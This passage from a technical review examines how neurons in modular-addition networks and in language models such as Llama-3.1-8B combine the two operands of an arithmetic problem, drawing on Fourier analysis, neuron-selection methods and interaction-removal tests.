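| a + b | 1 | 1/2 | 40% |
| a − b | 1 | 1/2 | 40% |

The total variance is 5/4 and the interaction accounts for 1 of it, so the interaction share is 0.8.

The unit responds just as strongly to the difference between the operands as to their sum, so it is not sum-tuned, even though its network computes sums. Only half of the interaction is therefore useful for addition. The interaction is a single product, so it has rank 1, whereas a wave in the sum alone has rank 2. On a heatmap, the unit has a lattice of bright spots separated by diagonal lines of zeros.

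The formula assumes that each unit has a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the single frequency to competition during training. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate depends on each frequency's initial size and how well its phases are initially aligned.

### How the unwanted waves cancel

The network's output for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. In Gromov's solution, the unit's weight for c is cos(wc + s + t). Multiplying the unit's sum wave by this weight gives

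½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2s + 2t)

The first term doesn't contain the phases s and t, and it is largest when c is the correct answer. The second term does contain the phases, as does every term from the constant or the other three waves. If many units share a frequency but have random phases, the first term adds up across units while the others largely cancel, so with N units the first grows in proportion to N and the rest only in proportion to about √N.

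Six units can cancel the unwanted terms exactly if their phases are chosen well. Let s take the values 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, and let t = 4s. The phase left in each unwanted term is then, up to sign, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 13 times s. None of these numbers is a multiple of 6, so each unwanted term sums to zero over the six units. The output is 3cos(w(a + b − c)), which depends on the operands only through their sum, although none of the six units is sum-tuned.

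With a single frequency, the output for the correct answer is only slightly higher than the output for the highest-scoring wrong answer. For p = 113, the difference is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.15% of the wave's amplitude. If the network uses all 56 frequencies with equal weight, the cosines add up to 56 for the correct answer and −½ for every other answer. A few frequencies give an intermediate margin.

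Trained networks show this cancellation. Gromov plotted the output for the answer 6 in a network with p = 97. With random phases in his formula, the Fourier transform contained weak traces of the unwanted terms, such as a peak for a − b = 6. After training, only the peaks for a + b = 6 were visible, so training apparently found phases that cancel better than random ones.

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, ten weighted sums of neurons feed the output, two for each frequency. The first, for frequency 14, is approximately

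44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb)

This equals 44.1cos(w(a + b)) + 0.5cos(w(a − b)), so the difference wave has almost disappeared. In all ten sums, the difference wave's amplitude is at most 4% of the sum wave's. A pure sum wave explains 93.2% to 98.2% of each sum's variance.

### The same input through ReLU

That transformer's neurons apply ReLU instead of squaring. Gromov reports that his weights also work with ReLU, although the network needs more units to reach 100% accuracy. But the interaction share is much lower.

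The interaction share of a ReLU unit's variance can be calculated by writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2. The pre-activation z has a variance of 1 and no interaction, so all the interaction comes from |z|. If the angles of the two waves are spread evenly around the circle, |z| is uncorrelated with z and has a variance of about 0.343, of which 0.310 is interaction. Interaction therefore makes up 0.310/1.343, or about 23%, of the unit's variance. The sum wave makes up only about 11%.

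If their pre-activations are additive, these neurons create all the interaction that the network needs to solve the task, even though each would count as mainly additive under a rule that required an interaction share of at least 50%. The output weights cancel the neurons' large single-operand responses in the same way as before, so those responses barely affect the answer.

### Where later networks create the interaction

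Recent studies have recorded the inputs to the nonlinearity in other kinds of network. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. An operand could be a number or one of 12 variables whose value appeared earlier in the prompt. For example, the prompt might contain "b = 17" and later ask for b + 19. The network has no normalisation layers, and its only MLP comes after the second attention layer, so neither an earlier MLP nor rescaling can mix the operands before they reach that MLP.

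Exoo and colleagues compared the vector that reaches this MLP with the sum of two contributions, one for each operand. The cosine similarity was very close to 1, meaning the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. When the researchers fed only this sum into the MLP for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, they got the correct answer 99.94% of the time, with about two errors. Linear classifiers could not extract the answer from the activations before the MLP but could do so afterwards.

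They also plotted neuron 70's pre-activations over all operand pairs. The plot closely matched Gromov's formula for frequency 11, which is a wave in one operand plus a wave in the other. This is one neuron from one training run, but the 99.94% result covers the whole MLP. Together, the plot and that result are strong evidence that the interaction arises in the MLP's neurons. The vector reaching the MLP was also nearly the same whether an operand was a number or a variable, so a grid recorded with plain numbers should also apply to prompts with variables.

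Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. The network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. Before it reads b, its state depends only on a. The pre-activation at b is additive because it sums a weighted copy of that state and a weighted copy of b's embedding. The nonlinearity (tanh, an S-shaped function) then creates the first interaction between a and b. In the final state, after the network has read the "=" sign, the signals used for the output fit a wave in a + b with relative errors below 2%.

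This network used six frequencies. Rangamani also measured how many singular components of each weight matrix the network needs to stay at 100% accuracy. The embedding, input and output weights each needed 12. In other training runs with six to eight frequencies, the number was always twice the number of frequencies, as one would expect, because each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and another for its sine. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next didn't follow this rule and needed 32 components. These are ranks of weight matrices, not of operand grids.

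The frequencies were also partly redundant. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, while removing four reduced it to 28.3%.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found an earlier interaction in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model received images of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

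When each number had one fixed image, the output of the model's attention layer mixed single-operand and interaction terms. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of that output, and they contained little of the single-operand terms. The interaction in this model is therefore present before the neurons apply their nonlinearity. The researchers attribute it to attention, which multiplies the information it copies from a token by an attention weight. If the weight varies with one operand and the copied information with the other, the result is a product.

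Kim and colleagues also combined the pre-activations into signals for the output, and a wave in a + b explained 87% to 96% of the variance in each signal. This evidence is less direct than the equivalent result for the 2023 transformer, because an image generator has no output weights for individual numbers. Kim and colleagues therefore had to estimate the combinations from activations recorded while the correct answer's image was already in place.

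Neurons in both this model and the one from *Assign and Add* could have strongly interactive activation grids, and telling the two cases apart would require their pre-activation grids.

### Does one account cover every architecture?

In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that transformers can learn two different mechanisms for modular addition, which they called the clock and the pizza. In a clock, attention produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), so the operands have already interacted before the MLP. In a pizza, attention only adds the two operands' waves, and the MLP has to create the interaction. The clock was proposed for networks with learned attention weights, and the pizza for networks that give every token equal attention.

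McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that one algorithm covers both. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after dividing by 91. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one candidate. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies typically grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

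An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding is an exception, because it uses all the frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or a learned embedding reduces the number of frequencies to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

Their algorithm is a template that deliberately leaves open how a network computes each part. The clock and pizza algorithms could both fit it, so it doesn't determine where the operands interact. Their measurements of neurons are more informative. In the first MLP layer of every architecture they tested, the pre-activations closely fit the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. In later transformer layers, some neurons instead fit a wave in a + b, and others fit a mixture of the two forms.

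*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) tested the clock directly, using a model published by Zhong's group. The researchers grouped neurons with the same frequency and looked for the main patterns in their pre-activations over all pairs. Two patterns accounted for more than 99% of the variance. When plotted by these patterns, the pairs filled a disc, as they do when the network adds the two waves. A clock would also have two patterns, but its pairs would all lie on a circle. The published pizza model had the same disc.

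Among hundreds of networks trained with a modulus of 59, the two kinds of transformer were nearly indistinguishable, and both resembled an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. An MLP that receives the embeddings side by side differed because its pre-activations had four equally large patterns, a cosine and a sine for each operand.

The phases explain the difference. If a network adds the embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both operands, so s and t must be equal. With side-by-side embeddings, they can differ. Equal phases also affect the cancellation, because the s and t in two of the unwanted terms then cancel each other out. In a network with squared activations, the average contribution of a unit to the output for c becomes

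cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor identifies the correct answer, but the first makes the signal's strength depend on the difference between the operands. For frequency 1 and p = 59, the first factor is 1 when a = b but only 0.0007 when the operands are 29 apart. For frequency 2, it is 0.997 at the same distance. A network of this type therefore needs several frequencies, so that some give a strong signal where others are weak. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observed the corresponding pattern in trained ReLU networks, except in the MLP with side-by-side embeddings. Once the operands were reordered so that each neuron's wave completed a single cycle, activations were strongest near the diagonal a = b.

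The evidence supports a common account of the first MLP layer in standard networks, in which the pre-activations are additive and the nonlinearity creates the interaction. The diffusion model's pre-activations were already interactive, so this account doesn't hold for every architecture. Waves at a few shared frequencies are more general, appearing in the transformers, the recurrent network and the diffusion model.

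### Multiplication and the order of the rows

Gromov's network could also learn multiplication modulo p, but he had no formula for its weights. In later work, networks trained on multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers ordered the operands.

When p is prime, the powers of a suitable number include every nonzero remainder modulo p. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication modulo p into addition modulo p − 1.

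The study analysed a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. When the operands were ordered by their exponents, the embedding had only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency. Reordering the operands reorders the rows and columns of an operand grid, which can completely change its Fourier transform. A spectrum with many frequencies may therefore mean only that the operands are in the wrong order for the task.

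### Limits for models trained on text

Ordinary addition doesn't require an interaction in the way modular addition does. A unit whose activation is proportional to a + b is additive and represents the whole answer. A language model needs an interaction at some point to choose the right output token, but it could do some of the computation with additive signals. Researchers therefore have to establish an interaction for each unit in a language model, whereas the modular task guarantees that one exists in the network.

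The training conditions are also unusually favourable. These networks do little besides modular addition, they have one vector per operand, and their training pairs come evenly from the whole grid. The numbers in ordinary text are not cyclic, and some are far more common than others. A language model's neurons also contribute to many tasks besides arithmetic, and several MLPs may have changed the operand vectors before they reach a neuron. So the modular results can't show how often a language model's neurons have additive pre-activations, or whether they use waves.

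Methods that work on modular addition may also fail on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a basis of directions in a network's activations, chosen so that features in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible. It isolated the features that matter for the computation in their modular addition transformer. But in two small language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the features still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores interactions.

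## What do arithmetic neurons in language models respond to?

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, so researchers who study its arithmetic have to choose which neurons' response grids to examine. Their selection methods differ, which affects how often they find neurons that combine the operands.

### Choosing neurons by where they write

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on plain addition and on three cyclic tasks about months, weekdays and hours, such as finding the month six months after August. The model apparently treats August as 8, adds 6, and converts the resulting 14 into February in later layers. When the researchers copied the part of the vector x that carries the answer from a months prompt into an addition prompt, the model never output a month, and in over 60% of cases it output the expected sum or that sum plus 100.

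The evidence suggests that the layer 18 MLP combines the two numbers. The researchers searched for small groups of directions in x that carry a single quantity, such as the starting month. They then replaced only that part of x with its value from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the answer changed as expected more than 95% of the time for both inputs in the cyclic tasks. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while replacing the part that carries the answer worked almost every time.

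To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues looked at each neuron's output vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to x. They measured what fraction of the vector's length lies along the directions that carry the answer, and kept neurons with a fraction above 0.4, a cutoff they chose by eye. For addition, the answer directions span 16 of the 4,096 dimensions of x, so a random vector would have a fraction of about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, were above the cutoff. The same procedure gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

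This rule doesn't use the neurons' activations, so it doesn't directly favour any type of grid. However, it misses neurons that combine the operands but write the result along other directions.

The researchers then set neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy. For the cyclic tasks, these figures cover additions of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Unmodified | Without the 28 | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
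|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. But the MLPs in the other layers were still running, so the 86.4% is not evidence that 28 neurons can add two numbers on their own. Most of the extra addition errors occurred with large operands, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

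### Split and mixed neurons

These are gated neurons, so each activation is the product of a gate and an up projection. Feucht and colleagues plotted the two separately, with a row for each starting month, day or hour and a column for each number to add.

In a "split" neuron, the gate responds to one operand and the up projection responds to the other. One example is the neuron described earlier, whose gate has horizontal stripes and whose up projection has vertical ones. In a "mixed" neuron, the gate and the up projection each respond to both operands. Neuron 8409 is mixed and has a period of ten. Its up projection is negative when the input is seven hours after 06:00 or seven months after June, and the neuron responds again to seventeen hours after 16:00.

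A split neuron creates an interaction by multiplying, but the size of the interaction depends on the shape of the stripes. Suppose the gate and the up projection are each on for one value in five. The activation is then on in one cell of every five-by-five block, and the neuron's interaction share is two thirds. A split neuron could also have a share close to zero, like the perfect multiplier described earlier.

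The label "mixed" doesn't indicate whether the interaction arose inside the neuron or in an earlier layer. Splitting the variance of the gate and up grids separately would show which, but Feucht and colleagues classify the neurons without doing this.

Each neuron's activation, averaged over all prompts with the same sum, rises and falls periodically as the sum increases. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to directions in x that represent the sum with the same period.

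These averages can make a neuron look sum-tuned when it isn't. For example, a split neuron with the response cos(wa)cos(wb) contains a sum wave and a difference wave of equal size. Averaging over many pairs with the same sum largely cancels the difference wave and leaves mostly the sum wave, so one needs the full grid to see both.

Individual neurons don't have to be sum-tuned, because the network adds their outputs. Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's contribution as an arrow in the plane for its period. For period 5, the arrows of six neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly towards the correct remainder. Similarly, in the small modular networks, units with different phases cancelled each other's unwanted waves.

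The researchers also changed the model's answer by making these directions encode a different sum, but they had to scale the signal up tenfold. Goodfire acknowledges that this is far above the natural range and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Why the type changes with the task

About 17 of the 28 neurons are split on the cyclic tasks, but none are split on plain addition. The neurons have the same weights in every task, so the difference must come from how the operands appear in x.

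Feucht and colleagues counted the 17 split neurons in the hours task, using weights rather than grids. For each neuron, they compared the gate vector's overlap with the directions for the starting hour to its overlap with those for the number of hours to add, and did the same for the up vector. They counted the neuron as split if, for both vectors, one overlap was at least 50% larger than the other. A neuron would count even if both vectors favoured the same operand, so fewer than 17 may divide the operands between the two vectors.

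On plain addition, replacing one operand's part of x just before layer 18 worked only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that the operands may be more "fused" there. Earlier layers may have already combined them, in which case the gate and up grids would contain an interaction before the neuron multiplies anything. Or the two numbers may share directions in x because both are ordinary numbers, whereas a month and a count of months are easier to tell apart. A weight vector that picked up one number would then also pick up the other, but the gate and up grids could still be additive. The interaction shares of these two grids would help decide between the explanations.

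The change is unlikely to be only a side effect of how the researchers found the directions, because the grids of neuron 12728, which is split on all three cyclic tasks, also look less split on addition.

### Two parity neurons

Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. Neuron 1712, the "even" neuron described earlier, fires only when both numbers are even. The other, 10297, fires when one number is even and the other is odd. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction within the subspace for the answer, but the even neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push x in opposite directions.

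Setting just these two neurons to zero shifted probability from the correct month to neighbouring months with the wrong parity. The longer periods can locate the sum only approximately, and the parity neurons help separate it from adjacent numbers.

The two grids show different types of interaction. If the even neuron had one value for two even numbers and another for every other pair, it would have the AND pattern and an interaction share of one third. If the odd neuron fired equally for even plus odd and for odd plus even, it would have the XOR pattern and an interaction share of 100%.

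A threshold on a sum could produce the even neuron's pattern. The neuron's gate responds to both operands, while its up projection is negative on most prompts and depends only slightly on them. The gate's soft threshold may therefore create most of the interaction, even though the neuron can multiply. However, a threshold on a sum couldn't produce the odd neuron's pattern if that pattern is a full XOR.

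### Heuristic neurons

The earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest average effect in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 in total. These neurons make up about 1.5% of each layer, but replacing the others in those layers with their average activations left most of the model's performance intact.

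They describe each neuron as a heuristic, a simple rule that covers many operand pairs. Some rules need only one operand and others need both:

| Rule applies to | Example | Operands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operand range | One operand is between 100 and 200 | One |
| Operand modulo | The first operand is even | One |
| Result range | The answer is between 150 and 180 | Both |
| Result modulo | The answer leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 | Both |
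| Identical operands | The operands are equal | Both |

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron's heuristic "direct" if the neuron responds to both operands and its output vector raises the probability of suitable answers. In an "indirect" heuristic, the neuron responds to a single operand, and its output vector often carries information for later layers instead.

To assign these labels automatically, the researchers compared all the prompts that fit a rule with an equal number of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron got the label. For result rules, they first multiplied each activation by a measure of how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes the correct answer. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons had at least one.

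One causal test zeroed all neurons with a given label. On prompts that fit that label's rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The loss was partial because each prompt fits several rules and some neurons stay off even for prompts that fit their rule.

The other test removed neurons whose rules matched a given prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training tested.

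These results show that the labels predict which prompts a neuron matters for, but not that the model uses the interaction in a neuron's grid, because setting a neuron to zero also removes its main effects.

Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. The model's errors therefore don't seem to come from a shortage of matching rules.

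The labels also vary somewhat with the format of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* identified 784 neurons in Llama-3-8B that mattered for addition in symbols, Python code and word problems. Of these neurons, 53.9% had the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For subtraction, the figure was 23.5%. The 60% cutoff could explain some of the changes, because a neuron near the cutoff can lose a label after a small change in its activations.

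That study found far more labels for results than for single operands. In the symbolic format, for example, it found 596 result-modulo labels and 17 operand-modulo labels. These counts are not proportions of neurons, since a neuron can have several labels. They also don't show that most activations depend on both operands, because result labels are based partly on the output vector.

### Anthropic's operand plots

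The Anthropic researchers' operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku show features of the transcoder described earlier, not neurons. Some features respond to one operand and others to the sum. Features whose plots show isolated points or a regular lattice act like entries in a lookup table, because they respond to particular combinations of operands or of their final digits.

One lookup-table feature is for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The blogger ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of the Anthropic article of the same name, notes that this feature promotes answers ending in 5. It covers 36 + 59 and every other pair with the same final digits, so the model doesn't need a separate entry for each pair.

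Other features respond to a number's approximate size. The Anthropic researchers concluded that one pathway estimates the size of the answer, another determines its last digit, and the model combines the two. They also found features that respond to operands or sums beginning with particular digits. Simple waves don't describe these features well.

A lookup feature that is on for one cell in every ten-by-ten block and off elsewhere has an interaction share of 9/11, or 82%. A threshold on a sum could produce this grid, as it could for the earlier unit that fires for a single pair.

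The plots can't show how many of the model's own neurons behave like this. Transcoders are trained to use few features at a time, which tends to give each feature a narrower and clearer pattern than a neuron has. Several neurons might jointly do what one feature does, or one neuron might contribute to several features.

### Neurons for digit positions

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. They ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries and grouped the prompts by the two digits at one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 belong to the same units group because their units digits are 7 and 1. They gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activation differs much more between groups than within them.

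A neuron with a high score is sensitive to the digits at that position, but it doesn't necessarily combine them. For example, a neuron that responds only to the last digit of the first operand can score highly. The selection is also broad. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one of the three groups.

The causal test copied one group's activations from one prompt into another. For example, copying the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the model's answer to 573. Over 200 such pairs, Llama 3 8B changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were much lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

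Even when the copied digits produced a carry, the most strongly favoured change was to the target digit alone. The groups therefore appear to compute each digit without its carry, and other parts of the model probably handle carries.

Baeumel and colleagues also plotted digit-by-digit heatmaps for the 20 highest-scoring neurons per digit position in each of ten layers. Each cell shows a neuron's average activation for one pair of digits, with the other digits varying. Some neurons responded to one operand's digit, and others to a digit of the result or its parity. The researchers suggest that Nikankin's heuristics may be parts of the neuron groups for each digit position. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results was in the units group.

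Those two neurons provide different evidence of interaction. In these additions, the hundreds digits never sum to more than 9, so the results from 900 to 999 lie along the outer edge of the digit grid. A neuron that applied a threshold to the sum of the two digits would also respond only to those results. The even-result neuron turns on and off repeatedly as the sum rises, which a single threshold can't produce.

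How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which neurons a grid can reveal. Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit, so at the "=" sign it only needs to predict the first digit of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons at that sign that passed their cutoff for the units digits. Someone who recorded a grid only at the "=" sign could wrongly conclude that the model has no neurons for the last digit, when it may compute that digit at a later token.

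### Patterns are not interaction shares

The studies differ in what they call a unit and in how they choose their units:

| Study | Unit | How the researchers chose units | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Neuron, with separate gate and up grids | Output vector lies along the answer's directions | 28 in layer 18 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neuron | Large effect on the answer | 3,200 per operation |
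| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | Neuron | Large effect in all three formats | 784 for addition |
| Anthropic researchers | Transcoder feature | Influence on the answer to a given prompt | Varies with the prompt |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Neuron, usually as part of a group | Activation distinguishes digit pairs | About 60% of each layer |

A neuron could meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, a neuron that passes information about the first operand to later layers could have a large effect on the answer, but Feucht and colleagues would exclude it if its output vector didn't point along the directions that carry the sum.

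The classifications also don't measure interaction. Suppose a neuron's activation is proportional to a + b on a grid from 0 to 300, and its output vector promotes larger answers more strongly. Its strongest prompts all have large sums, so under Nikankin's procedure it could perfectly match a result range at the top of the grid. But its activation is additive, so its interaction share is zero.

The procedure can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a neuron fires only when a is between 99 and 199 and b is at least 100. It is active for two thirds of the pairs that fit the rule "the first operand is between 99 and 199", which is enough to pass the 60% test. The procedure would give it a label that mentions only the first operand, although its response depends on both and has an interaction share of 28%.

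Result labels are also a problem because they depend partly on the output vector. For example, a neuron might be equally active for every pair whose first operand is at least 60, inactive for all other pairs, and strongly promote answers from 198 to 298. About 76% of the pairs with answers in that range have a first operand of at least 60, so the neuron would get a result-range label even though its activation depends only on the first operand.

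These constructed examples don't show how often such mistakes happen. Nikankin and colleagues also inspected many heatmaps by eye, which would probably catch an obvious case. But we can't use the number of neurons with result labels as a count of neurons with a substantial interaction.

None of these studies reports interaction shares, either for its selected neurons or across a whole layer. The closest measurement mentioned so far is Arora and colleagues' energy fraction, but it pools all the coordinates of an activation vector, so it doesn't give individual neurons' shares.

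The missing figures would be easy to obtain, because the 10,000 addition prompts that Feucht and colleagues used give a complete grid for each of the roughly 14,000 neurons in layer 18. Comparing the 28 selected neurons with the rest of the layer would show whether they combine the operands unusually strongly. If most neurons in the layer had similar shares, the 28 would be distinctive in where they write their output rather than in how they respond to the operands.

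## Does the network use the interaction that the grid reveals?

A unit's grid shows how its activation varies with the operands, but later layers may not use all of that variation. Suppose one unit has the response a + ab, another has b + ab, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is a − b, which is additive. The interaction term ab cancels out, even though both units contain it and setting either unit to zero would change the result.

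Trained networks contain unused interactions too. In Gromov's modular addition network, half of each unit's interaction is a wave in a − b, and the output weights cancel that half.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, have a similar problem. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the patches containing objects with ones from another image changed the model's answer, although a probe could read the count from those patches only poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise concludes that many of the features a probe relies on are readouts of a model's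 behaviour rather than causes of it.

### Removing a term or keeping only that term

The variance split lets a researcher edit an interaction without changing the main effects. Let h be the interaction term for a given prompt, m the overall mean and x the activation vector. The removal test replaces x with x − h, and the keep-only test replaces x with m + h. In both tests, the rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher checks whether it still gives the right answer.

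The two tests can give conflicting results. If later layers need only one of two signals, keeping either one is enough to get the right answer, but removing either has no effect because the other is still there. If they need both, removing one makes the answer wrong, and keeping only one doesn't correct it.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) analyses this problem for activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with values from another prompt. A component's measured effect includes its interaction with everything that bypasses it, which can make the component look more or less important than it is.

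### Three months and one answer

Arora and colleagues applied both tests to the months task described earlier. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to give the end date of a second period of the same length that starts on May 13. If A, B and C are January, March and May, the answer is C + B − A, or July. The two-month interval isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from A and B.

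They tested seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Besides months, the tasks used weekdays, musical notes and hours. They tested only the Llama models on hours, because the other models give each digit its own token, so 9 o'clock and 10 o'clock would have produced prompts of different lengths. Each combination of model and task had its own template, with ten versions that differed only in irrelevant details.

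The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B on the months task. The correct month was among the model's top three choices 85.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its first choice was correct 62.2% of the time, as given earlier. Arora and colleagues mostly report top-three accuracy because it depends less on the length of the interval.

After each of the model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31), they split the vector x at the last token into main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. For each interaction, they calculated the energy fraction (its size) and the mode fraction (its organisation), both described earlier. For the three-way interaction, the mode fraction measures organisation by the answer instead of by a difference between two months.

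The mode fraction can also be defined without waves. It is the fraction of the A–B interaction vectors' mean squared length that remains after each vector is replaced with the average for its interval. If all pairs with the same interval have the same vector, the mode fraction is 1. For the three-way term, the vectors are grouped by the twelve possible answers instead. Only 11 of that term's 1,331 modes depend on the answer alone, so a term with no structure would have an expected mode fraction of about 0.008.

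### Organised by differences the model doesn't need

The A–B interaction's energy fraction peaks at layer 15 and starts to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the three-way term grows sharply and becomes organised by the answer. This suggests that the model first computes the interval and then combines it with C.

However, the B–C and C–A interactions are also strongly organised by the difference between the two months in each pair. The C–A interaction even fits a valid alternative method, in which the model could compute the answer as B + (C − A). Neither measure can show which method the model uses.

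Arora and colleagues ran three control prompts to find out where this organisation comes from. One replaced the months with fruits. Another asked only for the month after C, so A and B were irrelevant. The third listed three talks and asked for the date of the second. In the two controls with months, the pairwise interactions could still have high mode fractions, but their energy fractions were small. The three-way term stayed close to zero on both measures in all three controls. Organisation by differences can therefore arise just from having several months in the same prompt, but organisation by the answer seems to require the task.

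One explanation starts with the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that a word-embedding model trained on such statistics places the months on a circle or a similar closed loop. The months still formed this shape when they removed every sentence that contained two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

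Their result concerns the vectors of single months, not interactions. But attention compares tokens using inner products, and the inner product of two points on a circle depends only on the angle between them. Attention between two months could therefore produce an interaction that depends on the difference between them, whether or not the task requires it.

### Which interactions matter

The removal and keep-only tests gave a much clearer answer than the two measures:

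| Interaction | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Largest drop in accuracy around layers 15 to 17 | Preserves accuracy until about layer 17 |
| Three-way | Sharp drop after layer 17 | Exceeds the unmodified model's accuracy after layer 17 |
| B–C or C–A | Little change at any layer | Sharp drop from about layer 15 |

The keep-only results need a baseline, because the edit affects only the last token at one layer. In an early layer, even replacing x with the mean alone may reduce accuracy only a little, since attention can still copy the months from their own positions afterwards. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested the mean alone. Before layer 17, adding the three-way term to the mean made little difference, so any accuracy at those layers comes mostly from attention copying the months after the edit.

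The three-way term also depends on the earlier A–B interaction. When the researchers removed the A–B interaction at layer 15 and recomputed the split in the later layers, the three-way term did not grow at layer 18 as it usually does. Its organisation recovered slightly in later layers, but its energy fraction stayed well below normal.

Feucht and colleagues also found their 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of the same model. Arora and colleagues suggest a possible connection but did not analyse individual neurons. The other models and tasks showed the same sequence, with a more gradual transition in the Gemma models.

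Removing the B–C or C–A interaction is a useful control because it shows that the model can tolerate losing an organised term. But these terms are also smaller than the A–B interaction. In one version of the prompt at layer 15, the A–B interaction vectors had an average length of 3.3, compared with 1.2 for B–C and 1.7 for C–A. (These averages leave out prompts where the two months coincide, which have unusually large interactions.) Removing the A–B interaction is therefore a larger disturbance, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

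### Changing the interval

Steering gives more specific evidence, because a disturbance that merely damages the activation is unlikely to move the answer by a chosen number of months. For each interval, Arora and colleagues averaged the A–B interaction vectors of all pairs with that interval. To make the interval four months longer, they added the new interval's average to x and subtracted the old one's. If the model uses the organisation by interval, its answer should become four months later.

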